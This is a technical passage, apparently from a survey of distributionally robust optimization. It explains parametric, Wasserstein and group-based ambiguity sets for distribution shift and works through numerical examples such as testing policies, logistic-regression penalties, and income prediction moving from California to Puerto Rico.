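where η(A, Y) is the original log-odds of a test and can be any function. Everything else keeps its distribution given the variables it depends on. The shift function s could be one number δ for everybody, or δ₀ for healthy people and δ₁ for sick people. The modeller can also shift several conditionals at once, such as the age distribution together with test ordering.

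To find the worst case, we could reweight the records for many values of δ and compare the losses. These estimates can be very noisy, and the search is generally hard because the loss can have many local peaks. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the expected loss near the training distribution by

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta .$$

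The gradient g and the matrix H are estimated from the training population. For a uniform change in testing, g is the covariance between the loss and getting a test among people with the same age and disease status, averaged over these groups. If tested people have higher losses than otherwise similar untested people, more testing raises the loss. When the length of δ is bounded by λ, fast algorithms can maximize the quadratic approximation, but the approximation becomes less accurate as δ grows.

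One test of the search used synthetic photographs of faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. Over 100 simulated datasets, the shifts it found lowered the accuracy of a gender classifier by 3.8 points on average, from 91.2%. A search by reweighting found shifts that lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, and it took about 200 times as long. Its estimates of accuracy under its own shifts were off by 6.9 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the approximation. The test shows that the approximation works for small shifts, but the shifts were simulated, so real ones may take a different form.

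### Does a parametric form rule out implausible shifts?

If δ₀ and δ₁ have no limits, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues show that worst-case subpopulations have the same problem. In their simulation, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 27% of the healthy and 73% of the sick. With disease status held fixed, the worst subpopulation can consist entirely of tested healthy people and untested sick people if it makes up less than 27% of the population. As the subpopulation shrinks, healthy people start to be tested more often than sick people once its share falls below about 54%.

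A parametric form alone doesn't rule out the reversal. The table gives the exact worst-case error rates for the simulation's settings. Results are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and means of 0.5 for the sick and −0.5 for the healthy.

| What may change | Healthy tested | Sick tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 73% | 25% |
| One δ for everybody, between −2 and 2 | 5% | 27% | 39% |
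| A general change plus an extra change for the sick, length at most 2 | 17% | 18% | 47% |
| Separate changes for healthy and sick, length at most 2 | 56% | 36% | 52% |
| Separate changes, no limit | 100% | 0% | 85% |

A single δ moves everybody's log-odds by the same amount, so however large it is, it cannot make doctors test healthy people more often than sick ones. With two parameters, whether this reversal is possible depends on how the modeller defines them. The two middle sets describe the same family of shifts and have the same bound of 2, but only one allows the reversal. The main advantage of the parametric form is that a doctor can look at the two testing rates and reject 56% and 36% as absurd, and the modeller can then tighten the set. A share of 0.39 or a KL radius of 0.2 is much harder to judge.

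For a uniform change of δ = −1, the approximation gives an error rate of 31.3%, close to the exact 30.8%. It is less accurate for δ = −2, where it gives 44.7% and the exact rate is 39.1%.

The choice of set can also decide whether the model should use the test at all. Changes in testing don't affect a model that ignores the test, but this simulation has no other features, so such a model can only guess and has an error of 50%. The full model's worst-case error is 39% under the uniform shift, so ignoring the test would be overly conservative. Under separate changes of length up to 2, the full model's worst-case error rises to 52%, and ignoring the test would be slightly better.

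A form that is too narrow can miss important real changes and make the worst case too optimistic, a risk that Thams and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a hospital introduces routine testing and tests 70% of all patients, healthy or sick. The error rises to about 42%, above the uniform set's worst case of 39%. This shift is realistic, and wide testing is the situation that the sepsis study identified as dangerous. The uniform set excludes it because no single δ can raise testing among the healthy while slightly lowering it among the sick. The set with separate changes includes it.

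A mistaken causal graph can have a similar effect. Their method also works if the modeller lets testing shift given disease alone and fixes the age distribution given disease and testing, but this does not describe a real change in testing. Suppose half of the healthy patients are old, and doctors test 60% of the old and 20% of the young. Three quarters of the tested patients are then old, compared with a third of the untested. If testing doubles from 40% to 80% while these age mixes stay fixed, the share of old people among the healthy rises from 50% to 67%. The calculated loss then includes an older healthy population that no testing policy could produce, and the set leaves out the real policy, under which the same patients get more tests.

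## How can a Wasserstein set treat features differently?

A Wasserstein set moves the people in the training data to new covariate values, whereas the sets in the last two sections reweight them. The modeller uses the transport cost of each move to control which features may shift.

Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, define the distance between two records as

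$$d=\sum_j c_j\,|x_j-x'_j|+\sum_k \delta_k\,\mathbf{1}[z_k\neq z'_k]+\kappa\,\mathbf{1}[y\neq y'].$$

The x's are numerical features such as age, the z's are categorical features such as region, and y is the outcome. The indicator **1** equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 otherwise. The radius ε limits the average cost per record. With ε = 1, a cost of 1 per year lets everybody's age change by a year, while a cost of 10 per year lets it change by only about five weeks. If the cost is infinite, nobody's age can change, however large the radius.

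An infinite cost on a feature keeps its value fixed in every record, which is stricter than fixing only its overall distribution. If age and the outcome both have infinite costs, their joint distribution stays as it was in training, and only the distribution of the other features given those two can change.

Sun and colleagues fix the outcome in this way. This differs from marginal DRO because a record keeps its outcome when its features change, so P(Y|X) can change. For example, if ill 60-year-olds are moved to age 50, illness becomes more common among 50-year-olds. Only the overall share of each outcome stays the same. This suits changes in how data are collected. In Sun and colleagues' example, an agency predicts homelessness from survey answers and then rewords the questions, which changes people's answers but not whether they are homeless.

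### From costs to a penalty

For logistic regression, we can work out exactly what the costs do. Let the outcome be 1 or −1, with the loss

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\log\big(1+e^{-y(\theta^\top x+b)}\big).$$

Suppose all features are numerical and unbounded, and the outcome is fixed. The general formula for the Wasserstein worst case then becomes

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_x\Big[\ell(\theta;x,y_i)-\gamma\sum_j c_j|x_j-x_{ij}|\Big]\right\}.$$

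The loss never changes faster than the score θᵀx + b. Changing feature j by t therefore raises the loss by at most |θⱼ|t, at a cost of cⱼt, so each unit of cost buys at most |θⱼ|/cⱼ of extra loss. Changing several features at once cannot do better than the best of these ratios. As in the earlier example with age and income, the best γ is the lowest price at which no move pays. Here that is exactly maxⱼ |θⱼ|/cⱼ, because at any lower price the worst case gains by pushing the feature with the highest ratio further and further in the harmful direction, where the loss eventually rises at almost |θⱼ| per unit. The worst-case loss is therefore

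$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\,\max_j\frac{|\theta_j|}{c_j}.$$

With θ = (2, 0.5), ε = 0.1 and unit costs, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the modeller fixes the first feature, its ratio falls to zero and the penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A cost of 4 on the first feature would give the same penalty for this θ, because both ratios would then be 0.5 and the penalty depends only on the largest ratio.

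The transport costs can change which model DRO selects. Suppose this model has an average loss of 0.40, and a second model with θ = (0.8, 0.9) has an average loss of 0.45. With unit costs, their worst-case losses are 0.60 and 0.54, so DRO selects the second. With the first feature fixed, they are 0.45 and 0.54, so DRO selects the first. If the first feature is stable, using unit costs means accepting a higher average loss to protect against a shift that will not happen.

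Equal transport costs also treat features differently, because their effect depends on the units. A coefficient of 0.002 per euro of income is the same as 2 per thousand euros, but at a transport cost of 1 per unit and ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.0002 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

The penalty can also overstate the effect of a realistic shift. A harmful change in feature j raises the loss at a rate of |θⱼ| times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcome. If that probability averages 20%, moving everybody's first feature by 0.1 raises the average loss by about 0.04, while the full penalty is 0.2. The increase gets close to 0.2 only if a tiny share of the records moves so far that the model assigns the wrong outcome a probability near 1. In the earlier example with absolute error, changing everybody's age by one year was enough to reach the full penalty. With logistic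 loss and realistic limits on the features, the penalty is only an upper bound, and possibly a loose one.

### Costs for groups of features

Some features belong together, such as the columns that encode a single categorical variable. A region variable with four possible values usually enters a model as three columns of zeros and ones. A method that selects columns one at a time may keep two and drop the third, which makes the model hard to interpret. A common remedy is the group lasso, a penalty that keeps or drops whole groups. Blanchet and Kang show in *Distributionally Robust Groupwise Regularization Estimator* that this penalty comes from a Wasserstein set with group-wise costs.

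Let group G have g columns, let Δ_G be the change in those columns, and let θ_G be their coefficients. The cost of a move is

$$\max_G\frac{\|\Delta_G\|_2}{\sqrt{g}},\qquad\text{and the penalty is}\qquad \varepsilon\sum_G\sqrt{g}\,\|\theta_G\|_2 .$$

At a cost of 1, each group can move a distance of √g. The most harmful move is along the group's coefficient vector, and it changes the score by √g times that vector's length. The cost counts only the largest group move, so all the other groups can move too without raising it, and their effects add up. For a two-column group with coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 and a single feature with coefficient 0.5, the penalty at ε = 0.1 is 0.1 × (1.41 + 0.5), or about 0.19.

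This sum makes the method drop groups. Every group the model uses adds to the penalty, because the worst-case distribution can shift that group's features too, so a group that helps prediction only slightly isn't worth keeping. Within a group, once one coefficient is clearly different from zero, a small second one barely changes the length of the coefficient vector, so there is little reason to drop a single column. If the groups' transport costs were added together instead, the penalty would depend only on the worst group, and the others could stay in the model without raising it.

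With groups of one column each, the largest-move cost gives the ordinary LASSO penalty. Adding up the costs gives the maximum penalty derived above.

A modeller can also give each group of features its own transport cost. A hospital that is about to replace one laboratory machine could group that machine's measurements and give them a low cost, with a high cost for everything else. But the set still treats every column as an ordinary number, so it can assign a patient 0.3 of a region. Sun and colleagues avoid this by letting a categorical feature change only from one category to another.

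### Setting the costs by how likely each feature is to shift

To set the costs, Sun and colleagues ask the modeller how stable each feature is. For a numerical feature, the modeller states a probability q that its value will change by no more than u. For a categorical feature with K values, q is the probability that the value stays the same. The costs are then

$$c_j=\frac{-\ln(1-q_j)}{u_j},\qquad \delta_k=\ln\frac{q_k(K_k-1)}{1-q_k}.$$

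Sun and colleagues define the cost of a change as the fall in log-likelihood compared with no change, so a less likely change has a higher cost. They assume that numerical changes follow a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially with the size of the change, and that when a categorical feature changes, every other category is equally likely.

Suppose the modeller is 90% sure that recorded ages will shift by no more than 2 years, and 90% sure that a person's region (north or south) will stay the same. In the transport cost, a year of age then has a weight of 2.303 / 2 = 1.15, and a change of region has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. A change of region therefore counts as much as a change of about 1.9 years in age, and a domain expert can check the two statements behind this ratio.

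The radius comes from a likelihood-ratio test. The modeller picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and sets the radius to ε = −ln τ. With τ = 0.8, the radius is 0.22, which is enough to change the region of one person in ten or to shift everybody's age by about ten weeks. The radius does not necessarily cover the shift the modeller expects. Under the assumed Laplace distribution, the change in one numerical feature has an average transport cost of 1, while the radii in the experiments run from 0.01 to 0.69. τ is therefore probably best treated as a setting to tune.

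Categorical features make training harder because the worst case can assign a record any combination of categories, and the training problem needs a constraint for each one. One of the test datasets has 267 records with 22 two-valued features, which gives about 4.2 million combinations per record and 1.1 billion constraints in total.

Sun and colleagues replace these constraints with a graph for each record. A path through the graph chooses a category for each categorical feature in turn. Each node records how many features the path has covered and its total cost so far. If two paths reach the same node, only the one that has done more harm to the score matters, because both can continue in the same ways. The longest path then gives the worst combination. With unit costs, the graph for each record in that dataset has only 277 nodes. Conditions on the nodes and arcs become constraints in the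 training problem, so a standard solver can solve the whole problem at once. When the costs differ, fewer paths meet at the same node and the graph grows, but rounding the costs to whole numbers keeps it small.

At unit costs, this was faster than an earlier method on all 13 datasets, by a factor between 1.6 and 408.

### How well the feature-specific costs worked

The baseline in the main comparison is a 2022 method by Selvi and colleagues, distributionally robust logistic regression with all the costs set to 1. Sun and colleagues used the same 13 public datasets, with 132 to 12,960 records each, and created 5,000 perturbed test sets for each trained model. They measured calibration error, which is the gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs, and AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

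| Measure | Largest improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|
| Average calibration error | 36.19% lower |
| Worst-case calibration error | 41.70% lower |
| Average AUC | 18.02% higher |
| Worst-case AUC | 48.37% higher |

Sun and colleagues plot plain differences on about the same scale, so these figures are probably percentage points. They are the best results across many datasets and settings, and typical gains are smaller. A very small radius gave little protection, and a very large one made the model too conservative.

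The test also favours the new method, because Sun and colleagues drew the perturbations from the same distributions they had used to set the costs. They also tried changing the stated probabilities, for example by lowering all of them by 0.2 for the test data only, and report that the method still performed well. But all the shifts were simulated. Only four of the datasets have numerical features, so there is less evidence for the numerical costs than for the categorical ones.

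### Why many features inflate the radius

According to Fang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, a radius that covers the true distribution with a given confidence shrinks in proportion to

$$N^{-1/\max(2,d)},$$

where d is the number of dimensions. With one or two dimensions, halving the radius takes four times as much data. With ten, it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much.

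The reason is that data are sparse in many dimensions. Suppose N records are spread evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube, each in its own small box with sides of length N^(−1/d). To turn the records into a continuous population, we have to spread each one over its box. With 1,024 records in ten dimensions, the boxes' sides are still half as long as the cube's. A better formula for the radius can't avoid this. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) cites a lower bound of the same order for any population that fills some region of the space.

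A radius of this size can make a model useless. With 10,000 records and ten dimensions, N^(−1/d) is about 0.40. If we use that as the radius, ignoring the constant in front, and set unit costs, a model whose largest coefficient is 2 has a penalty of 0.80. A model that uses no features and gives everybody a probability of 50% has a total loss of 0.69, so DRO would select it instead.

Fixing some features makes covering the true distribution even harder. If changing the outcome has an infinite transport cost, every distribution in the set has the same share of positive outcomes as the sample. If that share is 20.3% in the sample and 20% in the population, the true distribution lies outside the set at any radius. The same applies to a continuous feature such as blood pressure, because the distributions in the set include only values that occur in the sample. The usual coverage argument therefore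 cannot justify a set with fixed features, and the modeller needs another reason for the radius.

### Independent blocks

Chaouach and colleagues shrink the set by assuming that the variables fall into independent blocks. They build a small Wasserstein ball for each block and combine the balls. As data is added, the radius then shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the largest block instead of the total number of variables. With ten variables in two blocks of five, halving the radius takes 2⁵ = 32 times as much data instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. If each ball contains its block's true distribution with 97.5% confidence, the combined set contains the whole distribution with about 95% confidence.

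The centre of the set changes too. If the blocks are independent, any observed value of the first can occur with any observed value of the second, so 1,000 records give a million combinations.

One version of the set contains only distributions in which the blocks are independent. It is the smaller of the two, but it leads to a workable problem only if the loss is a sum or product of separate terms for each block, which log loss is not. The other version gives each block its own transport budget and works with many more losses. Separate budgets are another way to treat features differently, because the worst case can't use one feature's budget to move another. For logistic regression with fixed labels and a budget εⱼ for each feature, the derivation above gives a penalty of Σⱼ εⱼ|θⱼ|. With θ = (2, 0.5) and both budgets at 0.1, the penalty is 0.25, and it falls to 0.05 as the first budget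 approaches zero.

The independence assumption is hard to defend for prediction from tabular data. Age, income and education are related, and combining one person's age with another's pension produces records that don't make sense. Even if the features were independent, the outcome would have to be in the same block as every feature it depends on. Chaouach and colleagues have other applications in mind, such as separate disturbances to different robots.

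### Limiting the directions of movement

Features often shift together. On a hot day, electricity demand rises in many regions at once and follows a similar hourly pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026) study inputs that form a grid, such as demand by region and hour, and let them move only along a few shared row and column patterns. In effect, moves in every other direction have an infinite transport cost.

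Zhu and colleagues use rainfall maps with 80 × 80 = 6,400 cells. A fixed model predicts the average rainfall six hours later in each of 16 blocks. They found that perturbations with only 16 coordinates produce the same worst-case loss as perturbations of all 6,400 cells, because the model uses only the 16 block averages and changes that preserve those averages don't affect its predictions. With a Wasserstein budget, the 16-coordinate calculation took about 0.001 seconds instead of 0.67.

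Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the patterns that explain most of the variation in the data, did much worse. With the same number of coordinates, it missed 24% of the increase in worst-case loss under the Wasserstein budget and 94% under a budget that limits the perturbations' variances and correlations.

Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose. A restriction that keeps the full worst-case loss saves computing time but leaves the result just as conservative. If real shifts mostly follow the main weather patterns, the lower figure from principal components may be more realistic. A modeller can use Zhu and colleagues' bounds to judge how much worst-case loss a given restriction leaves out. But they evaluate an existing model and give neither a training method nor a faster rate for the radius.

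In *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead require that where a record's covariates move depends only on its original covariates, not on its outcome. Without this rule, the worst case in a Wasserstein set can move an ill patient and a healthy patient with identical covariates in opposite directions, so that the model becomes wrong about both. A new laboratory machine would not shift their measurements according to who is ill. But the rule has no effect if every record has unique covariates, because the covariates then identify the outcome. Marginal DRO has the same difficulty, which is why it needs a smoothness assumption.

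### Good performance without covering the true distribution

A set can lead to a good model even if it doesn't contain the true distribution. Blanchet and Kang only require the set to contain some distribution under which the true coefficients are best. This takes a much smaller radius, of order 1/√N for logistic regression if the logistic model is correct.

To compute the radius, the modeller estimates the covariance matrix of the features, draws random normal vectors with that covariance, and measures the length of each with the transport cost. The radius is the 95th percentile of these lengths divided by √N. Under the largest-move cost, the percentile is about 2.8 for ten independent features with a variance of 1, compared with 1.96 for a single feature. With ten features and 10,000 records, the radius is therefore about 0.028. The number of features has only a slight effect on the radius,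 and halving the radius takes four times as much data.

Fang and colleagues describe several other results that reach the same rate. In some linear models, the worst case reduces to a penalty, as above, so the guarantee can hold even if the sample doesn't resemble the population in every dimension. A 2023 result by Gao covers general losses, provided the true distribution satisfies a certain concentration inequality.

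Their own proposal avoids that condition by defining the set through the losses. The set contains the distributions under which no model's expected loss exceeds its training loss by more than ε, and it also limits the size of the values. The radius then shrinks at about 1/√N, even with outliers or missing data. But this definition means that any model's worst-case loss is at most ε above its training loss, so if ε is only large enough to cover sampling error, the set offers little protection in a population that differs from the one sampled.

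### One radius for sampling error, another for deployment

All of these rates concern sampling error, the difference between a sample and the population it came from. That error shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the radius should too. The difference between the training and deployment populations doesn't depend on N. If patients at the next hospital are three years older, they will still be three years older when the first hospital has a million records. A radius for deployment shift therefore has to come from knowledge of the shift, as it does in Sun and colleagues' method, where −ln τ contains no N.

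The slow rate for covering the true distribution need not carry over to deployment shift. The penalty derivation works around any centre, including the true training population P:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\varepsilon\max_j\frac{|\theta_j|}{c_j}.$$

The penalty doesn't depend on the data. The modeller needs the sample only to estimate the expected loss, and for models with bounded coefficients the error in that estimate shrinks at the usual 1/√N rate. When preparing a logistic regression for a chosen shift in ten features, the modeller therefore needs about four times as much data to halve the error, rather than 1,024 times as much.

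Confusing the two radii can also distort comparisons between methods. Sun and colleagues chose the baseline's radius by cross-validation on the unshifted training data, a way to control sampling error. They set their own radius for robustness to shift and reported results over a range of values. Their method's feature-specific costs and the different purpose of its radius could each explain part of its improvement in calibration over the baseline. A baseline with unit costs and a radius chosen for the same shifts would show how much the costs contribute.

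## How can data and domain knowledge decide which features to include?

Every set in the last three sections requires the modeller to know which features may shift. The simplest such knowledge is a list of groups. For example, a hospital may know that it serves four clinics and that the share of patients from each will change, but nothing else about the future.

### Group DRO

Group DRO takes a list of groups and lets only their proportions change. If P_g is the distribution of (X, Y) in group g, the ambiguity set is

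$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\sum_g \beta_g P_g:\ \beta_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g\beta_g=1\Big\}.$$

Each group's distribution stays the same, but a group that makes up 1% of the training data may make up the whole population in deployment. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture contains only the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore trains the model to minimize the highest group loss. In the four-cell example, the worst-case error is 25% if the groups are regions, 30% if they are age groups and 35% if they are the four cells.

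The groups may also depend on the outcome. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) uses the Waterbirds benchmark, where a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. The four groups combine the type of bird with the background, water or land. Most waterbirds in the training data appear against water, so an ERM model relies on the background. It classifies 97.3% of birds correctly on average but only 62.6% in its worst group. Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy to 90.6% but lowers average accuracy to 92.7%. Changing the groups' proportions changes how often a bird against water is a waterbird, so the ambiguity set includes a Y|X-shift, but only of this one kind.

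Group DRO needs a group label for every training record, and a lender that isn't allowed to ask about race won't have labels for it. It also needs enough records in each group. Five yes-or-no attributes define 32 groups and ten define 1,024, so 10,000 records would leave an average of about ten in each of the 1,024 groups. If a model's true error rate in a group is 20%, it will make no errors on ten records about one time in nine, and four or more errors about one time in eight. A group may therefore look worst only by chance, and group DRO would then give most weight to a few odd records.

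### Uncertainty within groups

Jo and colleagues address this weakness with a hierarchical set. The group proportions may still take any values, but each group's distribution may also move a short way from its training sample:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\sum_g \beta_g Q_g:\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\epsilon_g\ \text{ for every } g\Big\},\qquad \epsilon_g=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

Here n_g is the number of training records in group g. The distance W_∞ limits how far any record may move, whereas the Wasserstein sets in the previous section limited only the average distance moved. Records keep their outcomes and move within the neural network's internal representation of the photographs, where nearby points should have similar meanings. A group with 100 photographs gets ten times the radius of a group with 10,000.

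At each training iteration, the algorithm nudges a record's representation in the direction that raises its loss, stopping at the group's radius. It then increases the weight of groups with high losses and updates the model. This minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because some nudged representations may not correspond to any possible photograph.

To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group between training and testing. They rotated the handwritten digits in that group by 90 degrees, replaced waterfowl with seabirds, and replaced blond men without glasses with blond men with glasses. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the worst group.

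| Dataset | Group DRO, no change | Hierarchical set, no change | Group DRO, changed group | Hierarchical set, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds (corrected labels where unchanged) | 94.1 | 95.1 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

The gain on CelebA is large, and average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.3%. On the digits, the difference between the methods is smaller than the variation between training runs. All three datasets contain images, so the results may not carry over to tabular data, where a model has no ready-made representation in which nearby points have similar meanings.

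The radius formula is also better suited to sampling error than to the shifts in these tests. A larger sample of men without glasses would shrink the radius for their group, although it would add no information about men with glasses.

### Causal graphs and the size of a shift

Experts can sometimes describe how the variables influence one another, which lets the modeller build a set without listing groups. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) gives an example in which doctors prescribe drugs according to age, the drugs have different effects at different ages, and countries differ in their age mix. An extra arrow in the causal graph marks age as the variable that shifts. The age distribution may then change, while prescribing and drug effects at each age stay the same.

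This set is still so large that it includes a country where everybody is 95. An f-divergence ball with a small radius would exclude that country but include countries where the drugs work differently. The proposed method, RISe, uses only the distributions in both sets. Here those are the distributions with a moderately different age mix, which are also the ones marginal DRO allows when age is the only covariate that may shift.

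Knowing which variable will shift helps little without some idea of how far it will shift. Dropping an unstable variable from the model can make predictions worse if the shift is small. Thams and colleagues compare a model that predicts disease from age alone with one that also uses a laboratory test, which doctors order for half of the patients in the training population. The full model is better under a wide range of testing policies, and the age-only model is better only if testing falls substantially. A doctor who expects a moderate change in testing should therefore keep the test in the model and include that change in the ambiguity set.

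### Learning from past shifts which covariates to include

Experts may disagree about what will change, or not know. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose an inductive approach, in which the modeller first studies how real populations differ and then builds the ambiguity set from those differences. They contrast this with the usual practice of assuming a structure for the shift without checking it against data. The same group built the WhyShift testbed, where standard ambiguity sets brought no consistent benefit.

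Namkoong illustrates the approach with two case studies. The first concerns an X-shift. A model learns to predict income from people under 25 and must then work for older people. The steps are as follows:

1. Sort people into age bands, mostly five years wide, from 20–24 up to 75 and over.
2. Measure how much each covariate's distribution differs between the bands, and rank the covariates.
3. Let only the top K covariates shift, for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and train a DRO model for each K.
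4. Compare the models by their accuracy in the worst age band.

Namkoong applied this to marginal DRO and Wasserstein DRO, and performance varied a lot with the variables he let shift. The choice of covariates is therefore worth studying, whereas the choice of distance and radius had no consistent effect in his analysis of 10,000 DRO models. However, this variation doesn't establish that the top-ranked covariates are the right ones, and it means a bad choice can hurt performance a lot.

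Ranking covariates by the size of their shift can mislead because a large shift may have little effect on the loss. Suppose the four-cell classifier is applied to a population that is 90% southern and 75% old, instead of 50% each, with age and region still independent. Region has shifted more, so with K = 1 only region enters the set. But its shift alone raises the error by 4 points, while the smaller shift in age raises it by 5, because the classifier's error depends more on age. The error in the new population is 29%, above the region-only worst case of 25% at α = 0.25. Ranking the covariates by how much each shift changes the loss would have put age first.

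The case study is also difficult for marginal DRO, which can only reweight people under 25. It can give more weight to those who resemble older people, such as those who are married or work full time, but it cannot include a 50-year-old. A Wasserstein set can change the age in a record to 50, but the record would still have the younger person's outcome.

### Choosing a relationship that shifts

The second case study is the move from Nebraska to Louisiana mentioned earlier, where the distribution of public health insurance given income changed most. The model predicts whether a low-income person has public health insurance. Namkoong trained support vector machines with DRO methods that let the outcome and a chosen subset of covariates shift. Performance again varied a lot depending on which covariates were chosen.

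A policy expert might have suggested income without seeing the data. Louisiana extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more adults in 2016, while Nebraska did so only in 2020. Between those dates, the relationship between income and insurance would have differed between the two states. This may not fully explain the shift, but this kind of reason could justify letting the distribution of the outcome given income shift while holding other relationships fixed.

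The comparison between Nebraska and Louisiana uses outcomes from Louisiana, and the ranking of covariates across age bands uses the older people on whom the models are tested. Both case studies therefore show that the variables in the set matter a great deal, but not that a modeller could have picked the best ones before seeing the new population.

### Finding the features to which a model is sensitive

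A modeller with data from only one population can still ask which shifts would hurt a given model most. Liu (2025), in *Generalizable Machine Learning via Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts*, measures a model's stability as the smallest change to the data that raises the model's expected loss to a chosen level. To measure stability to changes in one feature, he puts an infinite penalty on changes in every other feature. The model is sensitive to a feature if a small change in that feature is enough to reach the chosen loss.

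On census data, a neural network that predicted income with 82% accuracy was most sensitive to the column that records whether someone is American Indian. Logistic regression, with 83% accuracy, was most sensitive to the column for farm work. So which feature matters most depends on the model as well as the population. Liu then trained a network to withstand changes in the American Indian column alone. This significantly raised accuracy for the racial group with the lowest accuracy, and did better than training the network to withstand changes in all features.

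A change in this column isn't a realistic shift, because people's recorded race rarely changes. The method probably helped by making the network rely less on the column. Sensitivity also doesn't measure how likely a feature is to shift. A modeller who wants protection in a new population needs features that are both likely to shift and important to the loss, but a single dataset can show only which features are important to the loss.

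When data from a second population exist, a modeller also has to avoid mistaking chance differences for shifts. If 100 covariates are stable and the modeller tests each at the 5% level, about five will appear to have shifted. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a procedure called SHIFT, which tests first for subgroups that a covariate or outcome shift has harmed and then for the variables that explain the harm. The paper tests SHIFT in simulations, where the true shifts are known, unlike in real data. In one, the outcome changed only within a subgroup, by an amount that depended on one covariate. In another, only that covariate's mean changed. SHIFT found the relevant shifts, kept false alarms at the intended rate, and detected shifts more often than two standard kernel tests, which tend to do badly with many variables.

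### Diagnosing a drop in performance

The decomposition in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, known as DISDE, helps to choose between kinds of ambiguity set. It splits a change in loss into X-shift and Y|X-shift parts by way of a shared population S, as the comparison of real shifts explained. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the covariates in the training and target populations, the shared density is proportional to

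$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

To turn the training data into a sample from S, the modeller weights each record by q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). This is the probability that somebody with covariates x comes from the target if both populations contribute equally many records, and a classifier supplies it, as before. In the earlier example, 80% of the training population and 20% of the target population are young, so a young training record gets a weight of 0.2 and an old one 0.8. Out of 100 training records, the 80 young ones then have a total weight of 16, as do the 20 old ones, which gives the even mix of young and old used before. Target records get the complementary probability, p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), as their weight.

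Namkoong pairs each step of the decomposition with a remedy. The last column of the table adds the ambiguity set that would suit it.

| Where the loss rises | Diagnosis | Remedy | Ambiguity set |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training mix to the shared mix | People who are hard to predict are more common in S | Reweight the training data | Marginal DRO |
| When the outcomes change within the shared mix | People with the same covariates have different outcomes | Collect new data or change the covariates | A set that allows Y\|X-shifts |
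| From the shared mix to the target mix | The target has "new" people who are hard to predict | Collect and label data on them | A set that moves records, if new data are unavailable |

Two employment classifiers that Namkoong describes show why the distinction between the two X-shift steps matters in practice. One was trained only on people aged 25 or younger and then applied to the general population. The decomposition attributed its loss of performance to the last step, because the training data contained no one older than 25. The other was trained on data that overrepresented young people but included older ones. Much of its loss came from the first step, so reweighting could help. Both shifts are in age, but marginal DRO over age suits only the second classifier.

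The target sample may be small, so the modeller also needs to know how precise these figures are. Cai and colleagues prove that if the classifier is accurate enough, the estimate of the loss on the shared population is approximately normal in large samples, so the modeller can compute confidence intervals.

DISDE measures how much of the drop comes from a Y|X-shift but doesn't identify the people affected. To find them, Wang and colleagues fit one model of the outcome to the training population and another to the target, then take the difference between the two predictions for each person in the shared population. They then fit a small decision tree that predicts this difference from the covariates. If one model gives a teacher a 60% chance of a high income and the other gives 30%, the difference is 30 points, and fitting the tree finds simple rules that pick out people with similar differences.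 Each branch ends in a group that a person can describe in a few words, such as college graduates in certain occupations.

### The missing language feature in Puerto Rico

Wang and colleagues applied the tree to an income-prediction model trained in California and used in Puerto Rico. As the comparison of real shifts showed, most of the accuracy loss in this move comes from a Y|X-shift. The tree picked out occupations that require language skills. English is dominant in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, but the original model had no data on how well people spoke English. According to Namkoong, a model trained in California with language features performed better in Puerto Rico.

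An invented example shows how adding a feature can turn an apparent Y|X-shift into an X-shift. Among business graduates in one place, 90% speak English well, and 60% of those have a high income. The other 10% speak it poorly, and 20% of those have a high income. In another place, only 20% speak English well, but the high-income rates for good and poor speakers are the same. Without the language feature, the model predicts a high income for all graduates. It is right for 56% of them in the first place and 28% in the second, which looks like a Y|X-shift. With the feature, the model predicts a high income only for good English speakers, and its accuracy is 62% in the first place and 76% in the second. The two places now differ only in the share of graduates who speak English well, which is an X-shift.

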